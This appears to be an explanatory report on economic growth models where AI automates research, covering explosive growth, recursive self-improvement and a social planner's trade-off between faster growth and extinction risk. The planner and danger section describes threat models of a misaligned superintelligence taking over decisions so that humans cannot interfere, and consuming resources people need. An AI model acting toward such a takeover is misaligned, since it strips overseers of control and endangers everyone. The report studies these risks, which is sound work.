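# Economic growth models with AI-driven research and the risk of misaligned superintelligence

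## Background: growth, ideas and the planner's question

Growth theory explains why average incomes rise over decades and what makes them rise faster or slower. The usual explanation is that people do research, which produces ideas that make everyone more productive. Over the past decade, some growth economists have asked what happens when machines do research too. A few have included in the same models the possibility that a very capable AI with the wrong goals ends humanity.

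Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, simplifies the problem to a single choice about whether to use AI that would raise this growth to 10% a year if nothing went wrong, but would carry a small, one-time chance of killing everyone. He asks how high a chance would be worth taking, such as 1% or 10%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones (2025) called this the Oppenheimer Question, after the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

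### What 2%, 10% and 30% a year amount to

Growth compounds, so modest differences in the yearly rate lead to very large differences in income within a working life. The table shows 40 years of growth in consumption per person, starting from $40,000, which is roughly the American average according to *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 40 years | Yearly consumption after 40 years |
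|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 2.2 | $88,000 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 45 | $1.8 million |
| 30% | 2.6 | 36,000 | $1.4 billion |

Economists often let growth compound continuously instead of once a year. Over forty years, this makes almost no difference at 2% growth, but at 10% it raises the total increase from 45-fold to 55-fold, and at 30% the increase reaches about 163,000-fold. American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and Jones puts American living standards today at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. Forty years of 10% growth would raise American living standards by roughly that factor again.

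The 30% row has some support in theory and history. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth in a fully automated economy to approach the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, which has historically been 20 to 30% a year. It is hard to picture what anyone would do with $1.4 billion a year, and the answers to Jones's question depend heavily on how much people gain from incomes that large.

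### Why ideas drive growth

A growth model is a short list of equations. One relates an economy's output to its inputs, and the others describe how the inputs change over time. A common form of the first is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is productivity, which in these models reflects the stock of ideas. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about one third in rich countries.

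Growth accounting uses this equation to split past growth into its sources. An analyst measures how fast output, capital and labour grew, multiplies capital's growth by α and labour's by 1 − α, and attributes the rest of output growth to A. If output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 2% a year, capital accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth in output per worker, and ideas for the other 1.3.

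That split understates the contribution of ideas. Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that capital alone runs into diminishing returns. A second computer helps a worker less than the first did, and old machines wear out, so eventually all investment goes into replacing them. Capital per worker keeps growing only because better ideas keep making more machines worth having. In the long run, output per worker grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*). In the example, 1.33% divided by two thirds gives the full 2%.

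Ideas differ from machines because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Economists call such goods nonrival, and Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for work that made them central to growth theory. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates this with a computer factory. A firm can double its output by building an identical factory with identical workers and equipment, and the second factory can use the same blueprints as the first. Doubling the physical inputs therefore doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it.

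Incomes therefore depend on the total number of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person. It takes a million computers to make a million workers more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet could serve all of those workers once someone had written it. Adding car workers produces more cars but no more cars per worker, whereas adding researchers produces more ideas that everyone can use. Patents can restrict the use of ideas, and societies sometimes forget what they knew, as happened with Roman concrete, but Jones notes that these complications do not change the main point.

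### Assumed, endogenous and semi-endogenous growth

In Solow's model, ideas improve at a fixed rate chosen by the modeller, and that rate determines the long-run growth rate. Tax policy, schooling and research budgets do not affect it. Romer made growth endogenous by having people choose to do research because it is profitable, so that the growth rate depends on how much research they do.

Semi-endogenous growth models are a later variant of fully endogenous models such as Romer's (1990), and the two differ in what happens when the number of researchers stays constant. In a fully endogenous model, a constant number of researchers raises productivity by the same percentage every year, and doubling that number permanently raises the growth rate. In a semi-endogenous model, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last, so a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower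 growth. Doubling the number raises growth temporarily and leaves income permanently higher, but growth then slows again. Sustained growth therefore requires a research workforce that keeps growing. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, concludes that the long-run growth rate of income is proportional to the growth rate of the number of researchers, which cannot grow faster than the population forever.

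This makes the 2% in the Oppenheimer Question uncertain, so a planner comparing it with 10% is making an assumption about both growth rates. Jones estimates that population growth accounted for only about a fifth of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better allocation of resources, and a growing share of people working in research. These gains cannot continue indefinitely, if only because the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%. Growth without AI might therefore fall below 2%. In the 2025 talk, Jones allowed for a pessimistic case in which AI is only the latest great invention and keeps growth at 2% for a while longer.

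AI could matter most in the semi-endogenous account. If population limits research, a machine that can do research removes the limit, because factories can make computers far faster than societies can raise and train scientists. Under some assumptions, growth then becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the limiting case, a singularity, output becomes infinite in finite time.

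### The planner and the danger

In these models, the decision is made by a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for the whole society to maximise a stated measure of total welfare, usually the sum of everyone's utility, now and in the future. Nobody expects governments or companies to behave this way. A company racing its rivals collects much of the reward from a powerful AI but bears only a small part of the loss if everyone dies, and Jones lists this among the reasons to suspect that the world spends too little on safety. The planner counts the gain and the loss in full, so the planner's choice is a benchmark for judging what real actors do.

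The planner also has to weigh the present against the future. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the weight on future welfare declines, so welfare t years from now gets the weight e^(−ρt). A year of welfare a century from now counts for 37% of a year today if ρ is 1%, and for less than 1% if ρ is 5%. If yearly welfare stays constant forever, its total discounted value is 1/ρ times the yearly amount, which equals 100 years of welfare at a discount rate of 1% and 20 years at 5%. If the population grows at a rate n and the planner counts every person equally, the effective discount rate falls to ρ − n.

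A more patient planner gives more weight both to the future that extinction would destroy, which favors caution, and to the future benefits of growth, which favor accepting risk. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, these two effects cancel exactly and ρ drops out of the decision, but in richer models it does not.

Jones uses "misaligned superintelligence" to mean an AI smarter than humans whose goals are not aligned with ours, so that people might be left behind or annihilated. The equations use a single number, the probability of extinction, to represent everything that computer scientists argue about, from how an AI would acquire bad goals to how it would get the power to act on them.

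Growiec and Prettner break that number into parts. They start from transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. The next step is a takeover, in which the AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. Whether people survive then depends on whether the AI is aligned, meaning that its objective is fully compatible with human welfare. A misaligned AI need not be hostile or conscious. If it needs ever more energy for some other purpose, it is dangerous because energy is finite and people need it too. They also describe a slower route to the same outcome, in which the AI starts out aligned but cannot correct its goals when circumstances change or side effects build up. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, so their probabilities cover only part of the danger from AI.

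Both papers link AI's risks to its benefits. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten survival in the worlds where it does most for living standards. Growiec and Prettner make the stronger claim that a growth explosion requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. By their account, transformative AI without a takeover would still raise growth somewhat, with no extinction risk from AI. If that increase were large, the planner would have a better option than either side of the Oppenheimer Question.

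### How the literature fits together

This research predates the current wave of AI. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) studied technologies that save or threaten lives and showed that, as people get richer, they may prefer safety to faster growth in consumption. Aghion and colleagues, in a 2017 paper published in a 2019 conference volume, added AI to the production of ideas and worked out when growth would explode. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) extended the 2016 framework to catastrophes that could end civilisation and found that the danger may first rise and then fall as a society grows rich enough to pay for safety. The Oppenheimer Question comes from Jones's 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, published as *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Jones 2024).

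In his next paper, Jones (2025) moved from whether to use AI to how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025, revised April 2026) added dangers that arrive with a delay. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) disputed the earlier work's premise that a society is perfectly safe if it stops developing technology.

Most of the models with an extinction term assume a number for the growth that AI brings instead of deriving it. Jones sets it at 10% and says that such a high value gives AI the benefit of the doubt. Growiec and Prettner explain why full automation would tie growth to computing hardware, but they get their 20 to 30% by extending the hardware's past growth, not from a research process in the model. The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* assumes that technology advances at a constant rate set outside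 the model, much as Solow did.

Some growth models do account for dangerous technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes Jones's 2016 model and Aschenbrenner's as semi-endogenous models in which inventors choose between conventional and safety technology. In an early draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), scientists produce both kinds of idea, and the yearly existential risk rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. But the scientists in that model are people, and the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which machines can take over research, has no extinction term. A reader who wants to judge whether AI-driven growth is worth the risk therefore needs two bodies of theory, one to estimate the benefits and one to estimate the danger.

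The size of the economic gain from AI is far from settled. Jones notes that in a semi-endogenous model, reaching 10% growth would mean raising the growth rate of researchers at least fivefold. If AI raised growth to 10%, people would be about 20 times as rich after 40 years as they would have been at 2%. If bottlenecks held growth to 3%, they would be only about 1.5 times as rich, but these equations do not imply that the chance of extinction would also be smaller.

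## AI as an input to research

In a growth model, AI can replace the workers who make goods and services or the researchers who produce ideas. The long-run growth rate depends heavily on which of these jobs AI takes over and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### The idea production function

Growth economists describe research with an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

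Here dA/dt is the number of new ideas per year, A is the stock of ideas, and R is the research input. Without AI, R is S, the number of scientists. A full version also includes a constant, which only sets the units.

The exponent λ describes how the output of ideas changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many scientists produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, four times as many scientists produce only twice as many ideas, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect.

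The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help on balance, as the microscope helped biologists. If φ is negative, new ideas become harder to find, mainly because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Fully endogenous models such as Romer's set φ to 1, and semi-endogenous models set it below 1.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

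g = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of scientists grows at the rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives the semi-endogenous result:

g = λn/(1−φ)

If λ is 1, φ is −1 and the number of scientists grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 0.5% a year. Neither the saving rate nor the share of people working in research appears in the formula. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also finds, in a related model, that population growth drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mainly affect the level of income.

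### Machines that do research

Suppose AI does a share β of all research tasks and scientists do the rest. The research input becomes

R = K^β × S^(1−β)

where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run the AI. In practice only some machines do research, but if that fraction stays constant it does not affect the long-run growth rate. This equation also lets plentiful machines make up for scarce scientists. If some human tasks were essential and hard to speed up, the gain would be smaller.

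An economy builds its machines out of its own output, so the model also needs an equation for goods:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

In this version A multiplies only labour, whereas in growth accounting it multiplies everything. This changes only the units of A, and it makes output per person grow at the same rate as A in the long run. The numbers of workers and scientists both grow at rate n, and people invest a fixed fraction of output in new machines. The growth rate follows in four steps.

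1. On a steady path, K grows as fast as Y, because investment is a fixed fraction of Y. The goods equation puts the growth of Y at α times the growth of K, plus (1−α)(g + n). Both can hold only if Y and K grow at g + n.
2. The research input grows at β(g + n) + (1−β)n, which simplifies to n + βg.
3. As before, steady growth requires (1−φ)g to equal λ times the growth of the research input, so (1−φ)g = λ(n + βg).
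4. Collecting the terms in g gives

g = λn/(1−φ−λβ)

The new term, λβ, represents a feedback loop in which ideas raise output, people invest some of that output in machines, and the machines produce more ideas. When machines do a larger share of the research, the denominator is smaller and growth is faster. As β approaches (1−φ)/λ, the denominator approaches zero and the growth rate rises without limit, and above that threshold the model has a singularity.

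Aghion and colleagues point out that if machines do all the research and λ is 1, an explosion is possible when φ is above zero, meaning that past ideas help new research on balance. Their original proof of a finite-time explosion contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and fixed. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a more elegant proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

### How far research alone falls short

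*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) provides the standard estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find. For the American economy since the 1930s, it puts 1−φ at about 3.1, assuming λ is 1. Research productivity, the growth each researcher generates, fell by about 5% a year, roughly three times as fast as the economy's productivity rose. Each 1% gain in the economy's productivity therefore made the next gain about 3% harder.

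That figure has to be converted for use in the formula above, because Bloom and his co-authors measured productivity with A multiplying capital and labour together. In the formula, A multiplies only labour, so the estimate must be multiplied by labour's share of income, about two thirds, which gives about 2.1. The growth of American incomes supports this estimate. The effective number of researchers grew by 4.3% a year over the period, and dividing that by 2.1 gives about 2%, which matches the annual growth of incomes.

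Explosive growth would therefore require machines to do about 200% of research, or 300% on the unconverted figure. They cannot do more than 100%, so automating research alone falls well short, though it still raises growth. If population grows by 1% a year and the threshold is 2, automating all research doubles long-run growth in income per person from 0.5% to 1%. The 0.5% is below today's 2% because the formula leaves out temporary gains, such as a rising share of people working in research.

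### Machines that also make goods

Now suppose machines also take over a share μ of the work that people do in producing goods. The labour input L becomes K^μ × L^(1−μ). Repeating the first step of the derivation, output per person now grows at g/(1−μ), faster than ideas themselves, because each improvement leads to more machines and the machines do more of the work. The growth rate of ideas becomes

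g = λn/(1−φ−λβ/(1−μ))

and growth is explosive once β/(1−μ) reaches (1−φ)/λ. The threshold is the same as before, but a research share of 100% can now count for much more than 1. If machines do all research and half of the goods work, the left side is 2.

The table shows the long-run growth of income per person for population growth of 1% a year, under the converted and unconverted estimates.

| What machines do | (1−φ)/λ = 2 | (1−φ)/λ = 3 |
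|---|---|---|
| No research, no extra goods work | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Half of research | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| All research | 1% | 0.5% |
| Half of research, half of goods work | 2% | 1% |
| All research, half of goods work | Explosive | 2% |
| Three quarters of both | Explosive | Explosive |

Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) attributes the explosion to the increasing returns that come from ideas, with nothing in the equations to limit growth once an economy can build its workers as well as its machines.

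The formula also makes steady growth of 10% look unlikely. Suppose machines do the same share of the work in research as in goods production, and the threshold is 2. Long-run growth is 2% a year when that share is 50%, 10% when it is about 63%, and 30% when it is just under 66%. At 67%, growth becomes explosive. An economy that kept automating would therefore move quickly from 10% growth to explosive growth. A planner who assumes permanent growth of 10% is also assuming that automation stops within a narrow band or that something outside this model slows growth. These are long-run rates, however, and an economy could take decades to approach them.

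### Better AI researchers that write better AI

The estimate of 2 or 3 is an average across the whole economy, and the figure for AI research may be quite different. An AI company that automates its own research gets a feedback loop that does not depend on saving or building factories. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or faster ones, which then write even better software.

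To model this, let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let C stand for the company's stock of computing hardware. If AI can do every research task, the research input is C × A, and the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = A^φ × (C × A)^λ = C^λ × A^(φ+λ)

With C held fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). It rises as software improves if φ + λ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as requiring

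r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

where r is the return to research effort. If r is 1, research gets harder exactly as fast as the AI workforce grows, and progress continues at a steady percentage rate. Below 1 progress slows down, and above 1 it accelerates.

If λ is 1 and r is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes less than five, and the infinite series of doublings would finish after about 29 months. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so growth keeps slowing.

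This is algebraically the same condition as for an economy in which machines do all research and people still make the goods, but the conclusion differs because the values of r differ. A threshold of 2 for the American economy corresponds to an r of 0.5. For software, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

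The software loop is also faster, because companies can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI can do expert-level research at about today's running cost, a single leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

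Estimates of r are based on historical data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual reasoning, which is that returns look strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research if software has improved faster than the inputs that produced it. On a steady path, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. But in past research, the number of people and the amount of computing grew together. If AI researchers multiply while the computing available for experiments does not, the historical ratio may predict future returns poorly. Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need ever more computing as AI systems grow, and that the evidence on this is mixed.

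### Feedback between research sectors

Faster chips let companies run more AI researchers, and those researchers can help design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models this as an innovation network, a set of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others. Technological feedback runs directly from one research sector to another, while economic feedback runs through income, since higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

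A version with two sectors shows how the technological part works. Suppose the AI workforce grows in proportion to both software efficiency and chip performance. AI does a share f₁ of software research, where the return to effort is r₁, and a share f₂ of chip research, where the return is r₂. All other inputs stay constant. Growth is then explosive if

f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ > 1

The contributions add up, so neither sector has to pass the threshold by itself. If the return in software is only 0.8, the acceleration from fully automating software research dies out unless something else changes. The return is much higher in chips, where ideas have become harder to find only slowly relative to the rate of progress. Bloom and his co-authors estimate 1−φ at about 0.2 for Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which implies a return of about 5. Automating 5% of chip research as well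 would add 0.25 and bring the total to 1.05.

Those numbers only illustrate the mechanism, but Davidson and colleagues get a similar result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, combined with 5% automation in the other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks from hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated, so it does not forecast when a singularity will happen.

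The general condition, for any number of sectors, uses a matrix. Each entry shows the percentage by which yearly additions to one stock, such as software or computers, increase when another stock grows by 1%. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. With software alone, the eigenvalue is φ + λ, so the condition is the same as in the previous section. The framework also covers the economy with research machines, where the two stocks are ideas and capital. With a constant population, the eigenvalue for that economy exceeds 1 exactly when β exceeds (1−φ)/λ.

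### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build on this framework and try to measure the loop as it operates now, while people still do much of the research. Their benchmark is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

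- the return to research effort, r
- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability
- the percentage rise in AI capability from a 1% rise in software efficiency

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They estimate that each extra point requires about 15% more software efficiency, and they set r to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point also raises research effort by at least 15%.

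The available evidence suggests a lower figure. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the index score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points, and engineers at the company reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold. They also think the return is rising, so they do not rule out an acceleration soon.

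The threshold is very sensitive to r, so the gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance. In one of the listed estimates, software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the return is about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. The data are insufficient to determine whether the condition already holds, partly because AI companies do not publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

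Their model also separates narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become very good at improving AI software, where a computer can check the results quickly, without becoming much better at most paid work. Software efficiency could then accelerate, meeting the condition for software, while economic growth did not. A planner would gain little extra income from this.

Some accelerations might also be short-lived. If two steps of training use the same amount of computing and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing needed can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to improve the other step too.

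Growth accelerates more easily when the model includes the rest of the economy. More capable AI raises output or company revenue, which pays for more computers and data, which in turn make AI more capable. One version of this loop involves no software research, so growth could in principle accelerate through investment in computing alone. The same feedback made goods automation so powerful in the simpler model. The investment loop is slower than the software loop, and its strength depends on how much improvements in AI raise output, for which there is little direct evidence.

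### Why faster growth need not end in a singularity

Because these models use power functions, growth that is even slightly faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that this result is largely a product of the mathematics, for two reasons.

Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the choice of function. If dA/dt is proportional to A^1.01, A becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A), A still grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord finds the second form plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many others there are, because they learn a little from each other. Only a narrow range of functions gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity,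 and Ord says that duplicated work or harder-to-find ideas could easily push growth out of that range.

The more important reason is that the equations treat feedback as continuous, while real AI development proceeds in rounds. A system helps to design its successor, engineers train the successor, and only then can the successor start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so there cannot be a singularity, however large the improvements are.

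Ord proves that a singularity requires an endless series of rounds of improvement whose durations add up to a finite total and whose improvements add up to infinity. An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose computer speeds double after two years, and AI researchers running on those computers then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, computers would still eventually become about 4,000 times as fast every year, but there would be no singularity.

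Generation times are unlikely to approach zero, because large training runs can take three months or more and designing a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a much faster exponential rate once generation times stopped falling, and level off as the technology approached its limits.

This changes how to read a result such as a singularity within six years, but it does not make an intelligence explosion harmless or small. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and the calculated date is better understood as a time by which the model must have stopped fitting. Ord's path also looks more like the assumption in most planner models, where AI moves the economy from one constant growth rate to a higher one, although Ord's A measures AI capability,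 not income.

Ord notes that the software models also leave out the possibility that AI becomes more intelligent, and describe only AI workers becoming cheaper and more numerous. This omission may lead the models to understate how fast progress could be.

### AI as a searcher among ideas

In all these models, AI adds to the quantity of research. Another approach starts from the observation that most new ideas combine old ones, as when Edison drew on gas distribution networks to plan a system of electric lighting. The possible combinations are practically endless, and AI can help researchers find the promising ones.

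*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a growth model in which firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often, but bring larger advances and profits when they succeed. AI does a share of the research tasks and makes all combinations easier to find. The gain is proportionally largest for distant ideas, which encourages firms to combine ideas that are further apart.

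But AI also helps a firm's competitors. An inventor earns monopoly profits only until someone else produces something better, which happens sooner when everyone innovates faster. A shorter monopoly makes risky, radical projects less attractive. Bazzichi and colleagues find that, under some conditions, automating research at first leads firms towards more radical innovation but, past a certain point, leads them towards safer, more incremental work. Growth can still keep rising because small innovations arrive more often, but in some of their simulations it eventually falls.

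The order of these effects depends on how AI helps. In models by the economist Joshua Gans, AI fills gaps between things people already know. Moderately capable AI then favours incremental research, and only highly capable AI encourages scientists to explore further from existing knowledge.

Firms do not always choose the research that a social planner would. An ambitious discovery gives later researchers more to build on, but the firm that makes it does not collect that benefit. Bazzichi and colleagues show that if each innovation adds less than a certain amount to knowledge, firms choose combinations that are closer together than is best for society.

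## What limits the growth rate, and what the evidence shows

In the formulas for automated research, plentiful machines can make up for scarce people. If some essential tasks still need people, growth is much slower, because those tasks hold back all the others. Forecasts of growth with AI range from just above 2% a year to more than 30%, and much of the gap comes from disagreement about how severe these bottlenecks are and how long they will last.

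### Why a few slow tasks can hold back the rest

Suppose that making a product takes many tasks, and let Yᵢ be the amount of task i that the economy performs. Growth economists often combine the tasks like this:

Y = (Σ aᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights aᵢ reflect how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tasks replace each other well if σ is above 1, but are complements, each of them essential, if it is below 1. The earlier equation for research by machines and scientists is the case where σ is exactly 1.

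At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 1/Y = Σ aᵢ/Yᵢ. If every task starts at 1, the weights equal the tasks' shares of total cost. If machines then make tasks worth 90% of the cost ten times as productive, and nothing else changes, 1/Y = 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19, so output rises 5.3-fold. Making the same tasks a hundred times as productive raises output 9.2-fold. Even infinite productivity in those tasks raises it only 10-fold, because the remaining tasks are no more productive than before.

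Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti derive this ceiling for any σ below 1 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026):

highest possible output / current output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that currently goes to the tasks that become free. They apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they assume makes up a third of GDP, or half of what the economy pays to labour. The table adds a case in which nearly everything becomes free, and shows how many times larger GDP could become.

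| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

The gain from free software is tiny in every row. But the more tasks AI takes over, the more the ceiling on GDP depends on σ. In the last column, the ceiling ranges from a few times current GDP to thousands of times.

These figures are low partly because they hold the output of all other tasks fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could move into the remaining jobs. If they were equally good at those jobs, labour there would double, and at σ = 0.3 the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%. The formula also leaves out the new ideas that AI's cognitive work would produce, which account for most of the growth in these models.

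### How hard tasks are to replace

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, relying mainly on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. These studies typically find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates are upper limits for σ because firms respond to cheaper machines partly by automating more tasks. This makes production look more flexible than it would be if the set of automated tasks were fixed.

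Spending on computers also suggests that computing doesn't easily replace other inputs. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing were an easy replacement, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

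All this evidence comes from machines that could do only some tasks, so it is good evidence about what happens when those machines improve but weaker evidence about an AI that could take over the remaining tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to their different views of bottlenecks.

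### Bottlenecks inside research

Aghion and colleagues put complementary tasks into the idea production function as well. As long as people still do some of the research, the growth rate of ideas in their model approaches

g = (x/(1−σ) + n)/(1−φ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human research tasks that machines take over each year, and n is the growth rate of the number of scientists. Machines help by allowing scientists to concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so that each remaining task gets more attention.

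In this formula, growth depends on the pace of automation, not on how much has already happened. Automation can therefore continue for 150 years without growth speeding up, as has happened in the United States. Suppose σ is 0.3, the number of scientists grows by 1% a year and 1−φ is 2. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, ideas grow by about 1.9% a year, close to the historical growth of American incomes. At 4% a year, the growth of ideas rises to 3.4%.

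Steady growth of 10% would require machines to take over about 13% of the remaining tasks every year, which would halve the human share roughly every five years. If machines take over the last task, the formula no longer applies, and growth can become explosive as long as new ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

### A slow acceleration

To estimate how these forces might play out, Jones and Tonetti first measured what automation did in the past. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people do.

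They find that in American private business since 1950, the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. By 2023, machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but the tasks that people still did would have limited output.

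The least certain input is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. By this measure, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was actually only half as fast, their minimum estimate for the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Their later simulations depend on this gap. The paper is a preliminary draft.

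The simulations add a feedback loop in which automation leads to more ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In the slow case, machines keep improving at their past rate across private business. In the fast case, all machines improve at the past rate of those in the computer industry, which exceeds people's rate by 9.5 percentage points. Both cases use a σ of 0.3 and assume that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year.

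In the March 2026 draft, growth in the slow case reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had not changed. In the fast case, growth is about 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) presented an updated simulation in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. It raises growth in the fast case to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040 but changes growth in the slow case by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

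The updated fast case starts with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the long-run American rate, so the economy it describes has already left its historical path. Jones and Tonetti treat the two cases as extremes and expect the actual path to mix them.

What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3% of them, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback loop, b. When b is below 1, long-run growth is

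b × n/(1−b)

where n is population growth. In the slow case b is 0.95, so with population growth of 1% the economy is heading for growth of 19% a year. It approaches that rate so slowly that growth is still below 3% in 2075. At a b of 0.9 the long-run rate would be 9%, and at 1 or more growth would explode. Small errors in measuring past automation therefore make an enormous difference to the distant future. In the slow case, the three possible endings also look the same for the next 75 years, so growth statistics could not reveal in time which one was coming.

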